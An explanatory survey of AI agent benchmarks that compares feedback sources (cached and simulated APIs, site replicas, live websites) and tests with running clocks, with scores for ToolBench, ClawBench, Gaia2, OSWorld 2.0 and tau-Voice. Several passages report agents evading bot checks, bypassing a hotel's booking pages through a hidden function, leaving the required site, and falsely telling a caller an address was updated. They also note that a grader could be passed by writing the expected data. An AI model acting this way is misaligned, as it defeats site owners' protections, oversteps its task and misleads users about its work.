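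New payment systems for agents may make real purchases safer to test. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes several. With the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent receives a payment token that works only for a specific amount, currency, merchant and checkout session, and then expires. The Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of what the buyer authorised and what the agent bought. Such limits would cap the money lost if a test went wrong, but any unwanted goods would still have to be returned.

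*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) avoids returns by having agents buy data. Its 80 payment tasks use real USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, but the sellers are simulated and share one wallet. The agent has a budget and must decide which seller to trust. Before paying, it can compare the quote with the listed price, check whether the quote has expired and look for an earlier purchase of the same item. Afterwards, it can check what arrived and must submit an expense report. In 26 of the tasks, the main challenge is an adversarial transaction.

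Data arrives immediately, so even this benchmark doesn't test what happens when a parcel is late or the shoes don't fit. A careful buyer unsure about the size might pay a little more at a shop with free returns. DeepShop's requests can include a return policy, but its agent never has to return anything.

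## Where feedback comes from: stored responses, copied sites and live services

When an agent clicks "Buy" or requests a weather forecast, the environment returns feedback, such as a new page, a table of data or an error message. That feedback may come from a real shop, a copy of a shop, or a file recorded years earlier. Its source determines which mistakes the agent can notice and correct.

Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table for 7 August and types "8/7" into a form that uses day/month order. On the live site, it might see "8 July" on the next page, correct the date, and then find the last table gone. A copy of the site could also show the wrong date, but no other diner would take the table in the meantime. With a recording of another person's booking, the next page would show 7 August whatever the agent had typed.

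The table lists five sources of feedback, starting with the one furthest from real use.

| Source | What an agent can learn from an error | What it never meets |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Almost nothing, since the next page doesn't depend on its action | The results of its own choices |
| Stored or model-written responses | How to correct a request, if the response reports the fault | Lasting effects of its earlier requests |
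| Database built for the test | Which requests the rules allow | Outages and unannounced changes |
| Site replica | How a form, menu or checkout works | Bot checks, redesigns and real third parties |
| Live service | Whatever a person would learn on the same site | The outcome of any action that the test blocks |

Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, uses recorded pages. A program compares the agent's actions with those of a person who did the task earlier. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) object that an agent can't explore such a site, only follow the recorded route. If it opens a different menu that would also have worked, there is no page to show it the result. They checked 650 of the tasks against the live web and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. Scores on the recorded pages are still repeatable, so a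 model can keep improving on versions of sites that no longer exist.

### How ToolBench's scores drifted

ToolBench began with live services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 53,190 of these APIs, tested them, and kept 16,464 that worked and gave useful responses.

Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write the tasks instead of collecting them from users. They gave it the documentation for a few interfaces at a time and asked for requests that would need those interfaces. In one example from their prompt, which combines basketball news, cat facts and hotels, the user wants to name a kitten after Kobe Bryant and hold a party for it in Houston. ChatGPT also had to invent details such as addresses, which could make a task impossible if a service checked them.

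During a test, the agent called the real services. If one rejected a request, the agent could read the error message, change a parameter or try another service. But live data changes from day to day, so Qin and colleagues couldn't write a fixed answer for each task. They had ChatGPT judge every attempt at least four times and took the majority verdict. The pass rate is the share of tasks the agent completes within a limited number of calls. For the win rate, ChatGPT compares two attempts at the same task and picks the better one.

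An agent could also pass by giving up if it had tried all the services and received nothing useful. This rule is fair to an agent that faces a broken service, but it counts some service failures as passes.

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated four of the published tests some months later on the same 200 tasks. Two of the tests let the agent backtrack, abandoning a failed series of calls and returning to an earlier point.

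| Model and method | Reported pass rate | Pass rate when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with backtracking | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA with backtracking | 57.0% | 34.0% |

ToolLLaMA is a small model that Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench's own examples. With backtracking, it had narrowly beaten GPT-3.5, but in the repeated test it trailed by 19 points. On 200 tasks, chance could explain a change of six points but almost certainly not a fall of 23.

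Many of the services had stopped working. When Guo and colleagues called all 16,464 interfaces, only 44.4% responded properly. About a quarter of the calls failed because of faults the team could repair in ToolBench's local copies of the documentation. Roughly 30% failed for other reasons, such as lost connections, missing pages, changed parameters or refused access. The overall failure rate therefore overstates how many services had stopped working.

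The judge was unreliable too. Guo and colleagues used it to evaluate several runs of GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks. It labelled 23 tasks unsolvable in a run without backtracking and 68 in a run with it. ToolBench's software passed the agent on any task labelled unsolvable. The pass rate was 33.0% without backtracking and 50.5% with it, although the judge marked only 19 and 17 answers, respectively, as solving their task. In these two runs, the apparent benefit of backtracking came from changes in which tasks the judge labelled unsolvable.

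Qin and colleagues reported that ChatGPT agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons. When Guo and colleagues checked 50 cases of each kind, ChatGPT agreed with people on 68% and 56%. GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 74% and 78%, and they made it the judge in place of ChatGPT.

### Replacing lost services with a cache and a simulator

StableToolBench puts a program between the agent and the services. The program handles each request in up to three stages:

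1. It searches a cache of about 165,000 earlier responses for an identical request and returns the stored response if it finds one.
2. If not, it calls the real service.
3. If the real service is unavailable, GPT-4 writes a plausible response from the documentation and up to five real examples.

The program then saves any new response in a cache, so the next agent to make the same request gets the same response. For the models that Guo and colleagues tested, the cache covered 76% to 97% of calls.

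StableToolBench used three language models to determine which of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks were solvable, and kept 765. The model that judges the agents no longer reassesses this in every run, so an agent can't pass a task just because its solvability was uncertain.

To test the new system, the team disabled half of the tools that still worked. GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate with backtracking went from 73.2% to 74.2%, a change well within the noise. Without the cache and simulator, tool failures had lowered scores considerably.

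A change of judge could still make the scores drift. In February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-3.5 by 73.2% to 68.1%, but in results from May, with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5 led by 63.0% to 60.6%. The new judge is the most likely explanation for the reversal. ToolBench itself remains in use, and *ToolGate* (2026) calls it a widely adopted benchmark and data source.

### What simulated services leave out

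Guo and colleagues asked three people to compare real and simulated responses from 70 interfaces, and the participants could not reliably tell them apart. But a realistic response can still be false. The simulator may return any reasonable temperature for today's weather, so the test can't show whether the agent would have given its user the right one.

Errors are a more serious omission. Under the simulator's instructions, GPT-4 must leave the error field empty and write something useful even if most of the real examples are error messages. An agent that sends a faulty request may therefore receive a helpful answer and never discover its mistake.

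*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the team's next paper, measured this weakness by having a language model rate simulated responses from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's responses scored 5.93 when the real call had succeeded and 2.06 when it had failed. The team then trained a small open model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses, including about 10,000 failures caused by missing or incorrect parameters. On services it had not seen in training, MirrorAPI scored 6.86 for successful calls and 8.28 for failed ones. It doesn't imitate lost connections, which are common with real services.

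They also ran the same agents on 158 tasks using the real services, GPT-4o's simulation and MirrorAPI's simulation. Success rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, but they were clearly lower with GPT-4o. A simulator that rarely reports errors therefore doesn't necessarily make a test easier. The comparison included only tasks whose real services were working, so it doesn't show how agents cope with an outage.

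Neither the cache nor the simulator keeps track of what the agent has done. Suppose the agent adds a meeting to a calendar and then requests the list of meetings. The cache would return the same list as before. The simulator would have no record of the new meeting, because it receives only the documentation, the examples and the current request. An agent that checks its own work could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

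### From databases to copied websites

A database built for the test solves this problem. If an agent in tau-bench cancels an order, the next lookup returns a cancelled order. An invalid request also fails the same way every time, so the agent can learn the rule behind the error. The data is much tidier than a real company's, though, and the connection never drops.

WebArena uses copies of whole websites. Researchers run the copies on their own machines and can restore them to their starting state before a new run. An agent that leaves a required field empty can read the site's error message and submit the form again. If it deletes the wrong forum post, the mistake affects only the copy.

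In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) criticise WebArena for vague or artificial goals, shortcuts that real sites don't offer, and the effort of hosting it. They built imitations of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, and put them online for anyone to use. One of REAL's 112 tasks is to rebook the last place the user stayed in London and remind the landlord of the earlier visit.

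REAL's prices, messages and dates never change. The agent starts each task already logged in and meets no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. Testers can switch on slow connections or particular errors, such as a taxi app failing to find a driver, so they can repeat a fault that might occur only once a month on the live site.

Each site in REAL stores its data in the agent's browser, and the grader compares the data before and after the task. This method is simple and precise, but REAL offers agents very deep access to the browser, so an agent could in principle pass by writing the expected data there itself, which would not work at a real shop. For tasks that ask for information, a language model judges the answer. In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, completing 41.1% of tasks, while GPT-4o completed 14.3%.

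Few replicas exist because they take so much work to build, but coding agents are changing that. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built *MiniWeb*, a set of 65 connected imitation sites, by specifying what each site should do and having a coding agent write it. Six annotators worked on it eight hours a week for about a month, around 200 hours in total, on top of the researchers' own time. The best of ten small open-weight agents completed 54.7% of the 369 tasks. No agent succeeded at more than 24% of the steps that involved dragging or similar gestures, which are rare in older web benchmarks.

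### Live websites and the 90% claims

In early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a test with 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Xue and colleagues suspected the tasks were too easy. They wrote a simple agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results, and it completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. About half the tasks came unchanged from Mind2Web, and the rest were rewritten, new or taken from a related benchmark. The simple search agent completed 22% of a sample of the tasks. For the main test, they gave each agent a starting address and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every run.

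OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents claimed to score nearly 90% on WebVoyager, completed 61% of the tasks on the new test. Three of the five newer agents did no better than SeeAct, an agent from early 2024. Both benchmarks use live sites, so live feedback can't explain Operator's drop of almost 30 points. The new test had harder tasks and more reliable judges, which suggests that using live sites doesn't guarantee a demanding test.

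Live tasks can also become unusable over time. By October 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues had to leave out 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 because sites had blocked the agent or the tasks had become impossible or outdated. Xue and colleagues promised to replace such tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Replacing them keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from 2025 and 2026 may then be based on different tasks. OSWorld has the same problem with its tasks on live pages.

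Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites with strong protection against bots, since no agent could finish a task there. This makes the scores a better measure of navigation skill but less useful for predicting how often an agent would succeed on the sites a user needs.

### Blocking the final request

Most live benchmarks ask agents to find information, because an agent that places an order or applies for a job affects other people. A restaurant may hold a table for nobody, and an employer may read an application from an applicant who doesn't exist. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, found a way to test such tasks on 144 live sites without completing them:

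1. A person carries out the task and identifies the web request that would make it final, such as the one that places an order.
2. During the agent's run, a browser extension and a monitoring program watch the traffic while the agent uses the real site.
3. When the browser sends a matching request, the software records its contents and blocks it.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the run with the person's and decides whether the agent passed.

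The method suits only tasks that a single request completes. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out tasks with real payments or subscriptions that they couldn't safely stop, and tasks that need an identity document or a code sent by phone.

| Model | Success rate on 153 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
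| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

No model completed 68 of the tasks. Some of the low scores have little to do with websites. GPT-5.4 sent no web requests in at least half of its runs, so its 6.5% score mostly reflects runs that ended before it contacted any website. GLM-5 often worked until the 30-minute limit, while the people who recorded the reference runs took a median of less than five minutes.

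The success rates also include runs in which the agent never sent the final request. Across the eight models, 215 runs passed but only 111 triggered the block on that request, so at least 104 runs passed without sending it. The rules allow this if the agent had completed every earlier step and was then stopped at a permitted point.

The judge's verdicts matched human verdicts in 93.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and people passed 13, but they had no passes in common, so they disagreed on 23 runs. A judge that failed every run would have disagreed with people on only 13.

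In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products and had started typing the delivery address when the log stopped. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a failure to commit to the final step. But the shop's software had already sent a preliminary request with empty address fields, and that request matched the pattern for the final order. The run had lasted less than three minutes, so the test software may have cut it short.

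Even when the block works as intended, the agent gets no feedback on its most important action. It never learns whether the shop accepts the order, rejects the card or asks for a missing apartment number.

### Logins, bot checks and side effects

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures. Bot checks stopped it in eight, and login or registration stopped it in five. In seven others, it quit before the final submission. Some failures fell into more than one group.

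An agent can recognise a bot check and still fail to get past it. On the property site Zillow, GLM-5 met a button that it had to press and hold. It correctly identified this as protection against automated visitors and tried several ways round it. It then left for another rental site, although the task required Zillow, and submitted nothing.

An agent that stopped and told the user about the block would also have failed. Many users would prefer the agent to stop rather than try to defeat a site's defences, and the site's owner certainly would. A success rate on live sites therefore depends on both what the agent can do and what the owners permit. It may also depend on the researcher's schedule, since Pham-Dinh and colleagues met more bot checks as they sent more requests from one internet address.

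The safeguards against side effects aren't complete either. In a successful run on the scheduling site Doodle, the agent created an account before the software blocked its poll. In another case, an agent replaced a rental application on Zillow with a contact message on a different site, which a block designed for Zillow would not stop. Zhang and colleagues searched for words such as "submit" and "payment" in the other requests that could have changed data. They checked the 464 matches by hand and found no completed orders or other irreversible actions. They claim protection only for the final requests they identified in advance.

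### Real tools with realistic data

Toolathlon, the benchmark in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), combines live services with software that researchers can reset. It connects agents through 604 tools to 32 applications, including Google Sheets, the note-taking service Notion and the database service Snowflake. For email, it uses Poste.io, a mail server that runs on the researcher's own machine, because filling a real Gmail inbox with messages from hundreds of people would have required hundreds of accounts and a reset before every run. It also uses WooCommerce, a program for online shops, instead of Shopify.

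About two-thirds of the 108 tasks start with existing data. In one of these, the agent has to find students' homework programs in an email inbox, run each one, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course management system. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. The same instruction would be much easier to follow if the inbox held only one email per student.

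Each task has its own grading program. Some of these programs fetch current information, such as a train timetable, and compare it with the agent's result. As long as the source stays online, they can grade tasks whose correct answers change over time, the problem that led Qin and colleagues to use a language model as the judge.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 38.6% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best open-weight model, completed 20.1%. Li and colleagues found that all the models had trouble keeping track of errors from their tools. StableToolBench's original simulator would have hidden much of this weakness because it was designed not to return errors.

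### Reproducibility against realism

The best published results from these studies mostly come from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Source of feedback | Benchmark | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Mind2Web | Measures single actions, not whole tasks | – |
| Simulated responses | StableToolBench with MirrorAPI | 32.0% (GPT-4o) | March 2025 |
| Database built for the test | tau-bench banking tasks | 37.4% | May 2026 |
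| Site replicas | REAL | 41.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 2025 |
| Site replicas | MiniWeb | 54.7% (Qwen3.5-9B, small open models only) | October 2026 |
| Real tools, partly hosted locally | Toolathlon | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | October 2025 |
| Live sites, mostly finding information | Online-Mind2Web | 61% (Operator) | April 2025 |
| Live sites, submitting information | ClawBench | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | April 2026 |

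The table can't show how much harder live feedback makes a task, because the tasks and models differ from row to row. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores far higher on OSWorld and WebArena than on ClawBench, but ClawBench also has longer forms and more personal details to enter. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same task on a live site and on its replica, as Guo and colleagues did with their 158 tool-use tasks.

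There is some evidence that progress on replicas carries over to real sites. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small model on MiniWeb's replica sites and paired it with a planner that divided each task into steps. The success rate rose by 19.4 points on MiniWeb sites that the model had not trained on. It also rose by 16.1 points on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 points on WebVoyager, which both use real sites.

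A replica is the better choice for a developer who wants to know whether a recent change made an agent worse, because on a live site a redesigned page or a stricter bot check could also lower the agent's score. Even on a replica, the model itself can change, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without notice. A company about to use an agent on its suppliers' websites needs live tests, and should record the runs so that it can tell whether the agent failed or the page was broken.

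Replicas could also include more of the faults that live tests reveal. REAL already lets testers add delays and errors, and ClawBench's logs contain many examples of faults to copy. A tester could reproduce a failed login or a form that rejects a valid postcode, then give every agent the same fault. Bot checks would be harder to copy, because their designers keep changing them to stop programs that can now pass them.

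## Events and time pressure while the agent works

On a live website, a hotel can raise its price while an agent is still reading the page. In most benchmarks, nothing happens until the agent acts, however long it takes. *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) gives tau-bench as an example, because its environment pauses while the agent works.

This pause removes several conditions of ordinary computer work. New information can arrive during a task, such as an email that changes the plan, though a slow agent can still cope if it checks the inbox and adjusts. The screen can change between when the agent looks at it and when it clicks, which requires a quick reaction. The user can also speak while the agent is busy, which requires the agent to listen while it does something else.

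### One booking under two clocks

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for at most $200 and forward the confirmation email to a colleague. The agent needs five steps of 20 seconds each, so it submits the booking after 100 seconds.

| Time | If the world waits for the agent | If the clock keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The room costs $180 | The room costs $180 |
| 90 seconds | The room still costs $180 | The hotel raises the price to $210 |
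| 100 seconds | The agent books at $180 | The agent breaks the limit unless it checks the price again |
| 120 seconds | The confirmation is already in the inbox | The inbox is still empty |
| 140 seconds | Nothing changes | The confirmation arrives |

An agent might check the inbox once, find no confirmation email, and wrongly report that the booking failed. A test can reveal this mistake only if its clock keeps running while the agent works, so that the email can arrive after the first check. If the clock waits for the agent, the email is already there when the agent first looks.

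An agent that took 15 seconds per step would submit after 75 seconds and pay $180 under either clock, even if it made the same decisions as the slower one. A price rise at a fixed time therefore tests speed and judgement together. A designer can separate them by raising the price when the agent opens the payment page. Every agent then sees the change, and the grader can check whether the agent stops to ask the user. But this version doesn't test whether the agent is fast enough to get the original price.

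### How Gaia2 keeps the clock running

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five categories. The benchmark reuses a sample of 160 twice, once with faulty tools and irrelevant messages and once with other agents controlling the apps, for a total of 1,120 scenarios.

A scenario runs like this:

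1. Its designer schedules events, such as a friend's reply, at fixed times or at set delays after other events.
2. The agent receives a request and starts work. The clock advances by however long the model takes to produce each action.
3. Events that fall due in the meantime change the contents of the apps.
4. Before its next step, the agent receives notifications about emails, messages, cancelled rides and similar events. By default it gets none about new products in the shop, so it has to keep checking for those.
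5. If the agent chooses to wait, the simulation skips to the next event, so a three-minute wait doesn't take three real minutes.

The grader compares the actions that changed something with a correct sequence written in advance. An agent can read as many messages as it likes without losing marks. If an action should happen a time Δ*t* after an earlier event, the agent has to perform it at a time *t* for which

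Δ*t* − 5 seconds ≤ *t* ≤ Δ*t* + 25 seconds.

In one scenario, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is ordering the cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. It has to place the order between 175 and 205 seconds after sending the messages. An agent that waits the full three minutes then has 25 seconds to check for replies and order the cab.

The table shows success rates for some of the models tested, all of them from 2025. GPT-5 appears at three levels of reasoning effort.

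| Category | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (a series of changes) | 31.9% | 52.7% | 69.2% | 57.9% | 39.2% |
| Search | 26.2% | 64.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Ambiguity | 20.6% | 39.6% | 51.9% | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Adaptability (a reply changes the plan) | 19.2% | 30.2% | 40.4% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Time | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
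| Noise (faulty tools, irrelevant events) | 13.1% | 28.3% | 35.4% | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| Working through other agents | 11.5% | 24.6% | 17.9% | 27.9% | 20.4% |

The adaptability scenarios are closest to the email that changes a plan, but the change is fairly easy to notice. In one, the agent arranges for the user to view a property with a friend, Kaida, who may reply with a different property or time. The instruction mentions that she might do this, and her reply arrives only after the agent has finished the first part and reported to the user, so it never interrupts unfinished work. An agent has more trouble with an unexpected email that arrives while it is filling in a form, so these scores probably overstate how well it would cope.

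Gaia2's clock also stops whenever the agent waits for the user. In the hotel example, the price couldn't rise while the agent waited for permission to pay, although in practice a user might take an hour to answer. The timed scenarios last at most five minutes.

Random disturbances also lower scores. On the smaller set of 160 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 31.2% without disturbances, 35.0% at the lowest level, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. It scored higher at the lowest level than with no disturbances, so differences of a few points may be chance.

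### More thinking, fewer deadlines met

GPT-5's results show how thinking time affects success when the model and tasks stay the same. With more reasoning effort, its score rose from 31.9% to 69.2% on execution but fell from 5.2% to zero on the timed scenarios. That fall, from about 25 successes in 480 attempts with minimal effort to none with high effort, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Froger and colleagues then ran the timed scenarios without counting the time the models took to generate answers. GPT-5's score with high effort rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could evidently work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios but had acted too late when that time counted. It still failed the other two-thirds, and faster servers alone would not have fixed those failures.

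Letting the agent make several tool calls at once didn't help much either. It saved GPT-5 with low effort an average of 207 seconds per timed scenario, but the model's success rate went from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate went from 8.1% to 9.5%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should respond quickly on routine steps and save longer reasoning for difficult ones. An agent that knew its own speed could also end its wait early. For example, if it needs 40 seconds to order a cab, it could start preparing the order after two and a half minutes and check for replies just before sending it. This would not help it buy shoes the moment they come into stock, because it can't know when to start.

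People might miss some of these deadlines too. An average annotator could solve every scenario but took longer than all the models, partly because the test's interface is slower than a real phone. The study doesn't report a human success rate under the time limits, so it is unclear how many of the timed scenarios people could pass.

### Messages that arrive during a desktop task

OSWorld 2.0 labels its 108 tasks by the difficulties they contain, and a task can have several labels. Ten have a dynamic environment, six have continuously changing screens, and six require the agent to ask the user something. The table gives the share of tasks completed in *OSWORLD 2.0*, with the partial score in brackets.

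| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information during the task | 10 | 30.0% (45.1%) | 30.0% (46.2%) | 10.0% (22.0%) |
| Continuously changing screen | 6 | 33.3% (36.1%) | 50.0% (57.8%) | 0.0% (4.7%) |
| Agent must ask the user | 6 | 16.7% (52.0%) | 16.7% (43.1%) | 16.7% (51.9%) |
| All tasks | 108 | 13.9% (49.1%) | 13.0% (49.5%) | 8.3% (41.5%) |

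These figures are only indicative, since with six tasks, one more success raises the completion rate by 17 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better on the dynamic tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, but three successes in ten is weak evidence that changing information makes a task easier. An agent with a 13.5% chance on every task would succeed on at least three of ten about one time in seven.

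In one dynamic task, the agent plays an accountant who fills in a purchase order form according to a manager's rules in a team chat. While the agent reads the requests, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later she raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to work out which of its earlier decisions are now wrong and correct them.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form in order but missed a late approval for one colleague's software. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. The task is labelled dynamic, but overwriting the row had nothing to do with changing information. To separate such cases, XLANG Lab and its collaborators checked whether each run reached the intended difficulty and, if so, whether the agent handled it.

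### Screens that change before the click

In one hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving while the agent studies a screenshot and decides where to click, so the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

Even a small delay can make an agent miss a moving target. Suppose a button is 30 pixels wide and moves sideways at 40 pixels per second. An agent that aims for the middle has less than 0.4 seconds to click before the button moves away. A person can follow the button with the mouse. Careful reasoning can make an agent that works from separate screenshots more likely to miss, because the button keeps moving in the meantime.

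*OSWORLD 2.0* describes some tasks of this kind as structurally impossible for such agents, but Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. GPT-5.5 had repeated trouble with the pop-up, then read the website's code and called a hidden function that opened the checkout page, and it too got full marks. On another task, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that monitored the screen and pressed the keys.

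These two runs probably account for two of GPT-5.5's three passes on tasks with changing screens. They are evidence that it programs well, but they don't show that it can react to a moving screen. The dinosaur game is also labeled dynamic, so one pass appears in two rows of the table. A user might welcome the script in a game, but a hotel could reasonably object to an agent that bypasses its booking pages.

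### Stopping to ask the user

In one of the six tasks that require a question, the agent completes a US visa document for a student. The programme costs $18,000, but the student's bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 asked about the shortfall, checked the corrected certificate, and then submitted. The grader still took off marks because of a problem with how it compared answers, so a run that handled the question well could count as incomplete.

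In a published example from this task, an agent became suspicious of the replacement certificate because the file was in a hidden folder with a random name and had the same account number and deposit date as the first certificate. The agent asked the user about this before continuing. The odd location probably resulted from how the benchmark delivers files, but a careful assistant would be right to question it.

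XLANG Lab and its collaborators had people check the simulated user's answers at 20 points in each of 20 tasks and found all of them reasonable. The check covered the quality of the answers, but not how agents cope with a user who answers late.

### Customers who talk over the agent

In a text chat, the simulated customer doesn't notice if the agent thinks for a minute before replying, but on the telephone a long silence is part of the conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 tasks from tau2-bench into telephone calls: 114 for retail, 50 for an airline and 114 for telecom.

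The simulated caller works in stages:

1. GPT-4.1 writes what the caller wants to say, with short sentences and fillers such as "um".
2. A speech program reads it aloud in one of seven voices, some with non-American accents.
3. In the realistic version, the test software adds traffic noise, coughs, dropped fragments of sound and the distortion of a telephone line.
4. The software passes the sound to the agent in pieces of 200 milliseconds and takes 200 milliseconds of the agent's speech in return.
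5. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt. Another decides whether the caller should just say "mm-hmm".

The caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it never mishears the agent. The clean version of the test has American accents, no background noise and no interruptions from the caller.

| System | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
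|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's voice agent | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's voice agent | – | 31% | 26% |

Sierra's *τ-voice*, a later account of the benchmark, describes the tasks, tools, policies and grader as identical to those of the text version. Readers can therefore compare scores on the same problems, but the table still mixes the effect of speech with differences between models. Ray and colleagues did not run the voice models on the tasks as text, so some of the gap to GPT-5 may exist because GPT-5 is better at the tasks. The drop from clean to realistic speech is better evidence about speech itself, because each model serves as its own baseline.

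Results also differed widely between subject areas, which the overall averages don't show. In telecom, xAI's agent completed 58% of the tasks with clean speech, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1 in text. In retail, xAI's agent completed 48% and GPT-4.1 completed 76%.

Ray and colleagues then added one disturbance at a time to the retail calls. Accents lowered the average success rate by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the success rate by 18 points for xAI's agent but only one point for Google's, so a company with customers from many countries should test the agent it plans to use. The accents came from synthetic voices, so these results are less certain than results from recordings of real callers would be.

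The agents also had different faults in conversation. OpenAI's agent replied reliably but ignored only 6% of the sounds and remarks that called for no response. xAI's agent interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns. In one call, the caller said "Give me a moment" to somebody else, and Google's agent stopped talking and replied, "Sure, take your time."

Most failures had more ordinary causes. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77. Agents often misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out, and then couldn't open the account. In one call, the agent told the customer it had updated the address but never made the change. This error could also happen in text, but a customer on the phone has no written record to check.

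### Newer voice agents and the price of a pause

The voice agents in this comparison date from December 2025 to February 2026, so their scores probably understate what voice agents can do now. OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026 and describes it in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) as its first voice model with reasoning on a par with GPT-5. The gap between voice and text may therefore have narrowed, but a fair comparison would also need newer text models.

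GPT-Realtime-2 is also more accurate when it takes longer to respond. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it takes 1.12 seconds to produce speech at minimal effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, while its score on a set of spoken reasoning questions rises from 71.8% to 96.6%. That gain seems worth the extra 1.2 seconds on those questions, but the article describes both delays as slow for live conversation, which works best with pauses of less than half a second.

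The success rate in tau-Voice would probably not reflect the longer pause. The simulated caller waits at least five seconds after speaking before it speaks again, so it would stay quiet during the model's reasoning. A real caller might say "Hello?" after two seconds. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than a real one. They also leave delays from tool calls to future work, so it is unclear how agents would handle a customer who changes her mind during a slow database search.

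*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice agents can make several tool calls correctly when people speak with natural hesitations.

### Fair timing and repeatable runs

A running clock makes a score depend on the computers that run the model. If two companies host the same open-weight model and one runs it twice as fast, that company's agent will meet more deadlines. The difference matters to a customer choosing between the companies, but it makes it harder for a researcher to compare models. The same agent could also fail a task when the server is busy and pass it the next day.

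| Problem | Gaia2 | OSWorld 2.0 | tau-Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow servers | Counts thinking time but makes allowances for outages and usage limits | Moving screens keep moving while the agent thinks | Measures time by the length of the audio, not by a real clock |
| Repeating a run | Uses scheduled events and, for most models, three attempts per scenario | Fixes the versions of the tasks, websites and software | Repeats the same noise and dropouts from a stored setting |
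| Slower but better models | Tests timed scenarios with and without thinking time | Limits the number of steps and scores only the final state | Reports delays separately from success |

Because tau-Voice is separated from real time, its simulated caller can use a capable but slow language model without leaving the agent in silence. The researchers can also control exactly when the caller interrupts, which they say is harder in a test that streams speech in real time. The same settings can still produce different conversations, because the models vary between runs.

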